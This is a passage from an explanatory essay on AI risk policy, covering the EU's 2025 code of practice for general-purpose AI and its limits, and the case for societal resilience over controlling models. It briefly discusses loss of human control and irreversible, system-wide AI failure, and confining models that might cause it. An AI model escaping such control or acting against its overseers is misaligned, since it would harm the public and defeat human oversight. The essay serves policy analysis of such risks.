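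The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, requires signatories to always consider four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also draw up their own list of other large-scale risks, using what they know about the model, similar models, and past incidents and near misses. They must run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour and report serious incidents.

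The duty to look beyond the four named dangers improves on a fixed list, but the company still ends up with a list. It can compile that list conscientiously and leave out the failure that matters most, and no regulator can check the list against possibilities that nobody has thought of. The duties to run open-ended tests and report incidents are easier to enforce, because an inspector can ask how many hours the tests took, who did them and what the company did about anything odd.

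### Resilience and its limits

Kapoor and colleagues put less faith in controlling the models themselves. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want many kinds of defence, of which alignment is only one. They call resilience the most neglected component and say it "must become central". When they announced a new research organisation in November 2026, they promised proposals for improving resilience.

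Resilience here means a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever caused it. A hospital that can treat patients for a week without its computers is better prepared for an AI failure, a cyberattack or a flood. The hospital doesn't have to decide which of these is most likely, or whose forecast of AI progress to believe.

That is an advantage because people disagree so much about the forecasts, yet both sides could agree to keep the hospital's paper records. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens summarises that argument but thinks AI might change human life more than any earlier technology.

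The case for relying mainly on resilience depends partly on how much time people have to notice failures and adapt. Kapoor and colleagues expect institutions to adopt AI more slowly than its abilities grow, which would provide some of that time. But if Pendleton and colleagues are right about critical infrastructure, adoption there is already outpacing the safeguards.

Resilience also depends on enough people and institutions surviving to carry out the recovery. If a failure might be irreversible and system-wide, people would have to prevent it without knowing what it was, by denying any AI system that might cause it the means to do so. A developer can do this for a model she runs on her own computers, as long as the barriers around it hold, but not after she has published the model's parameters.
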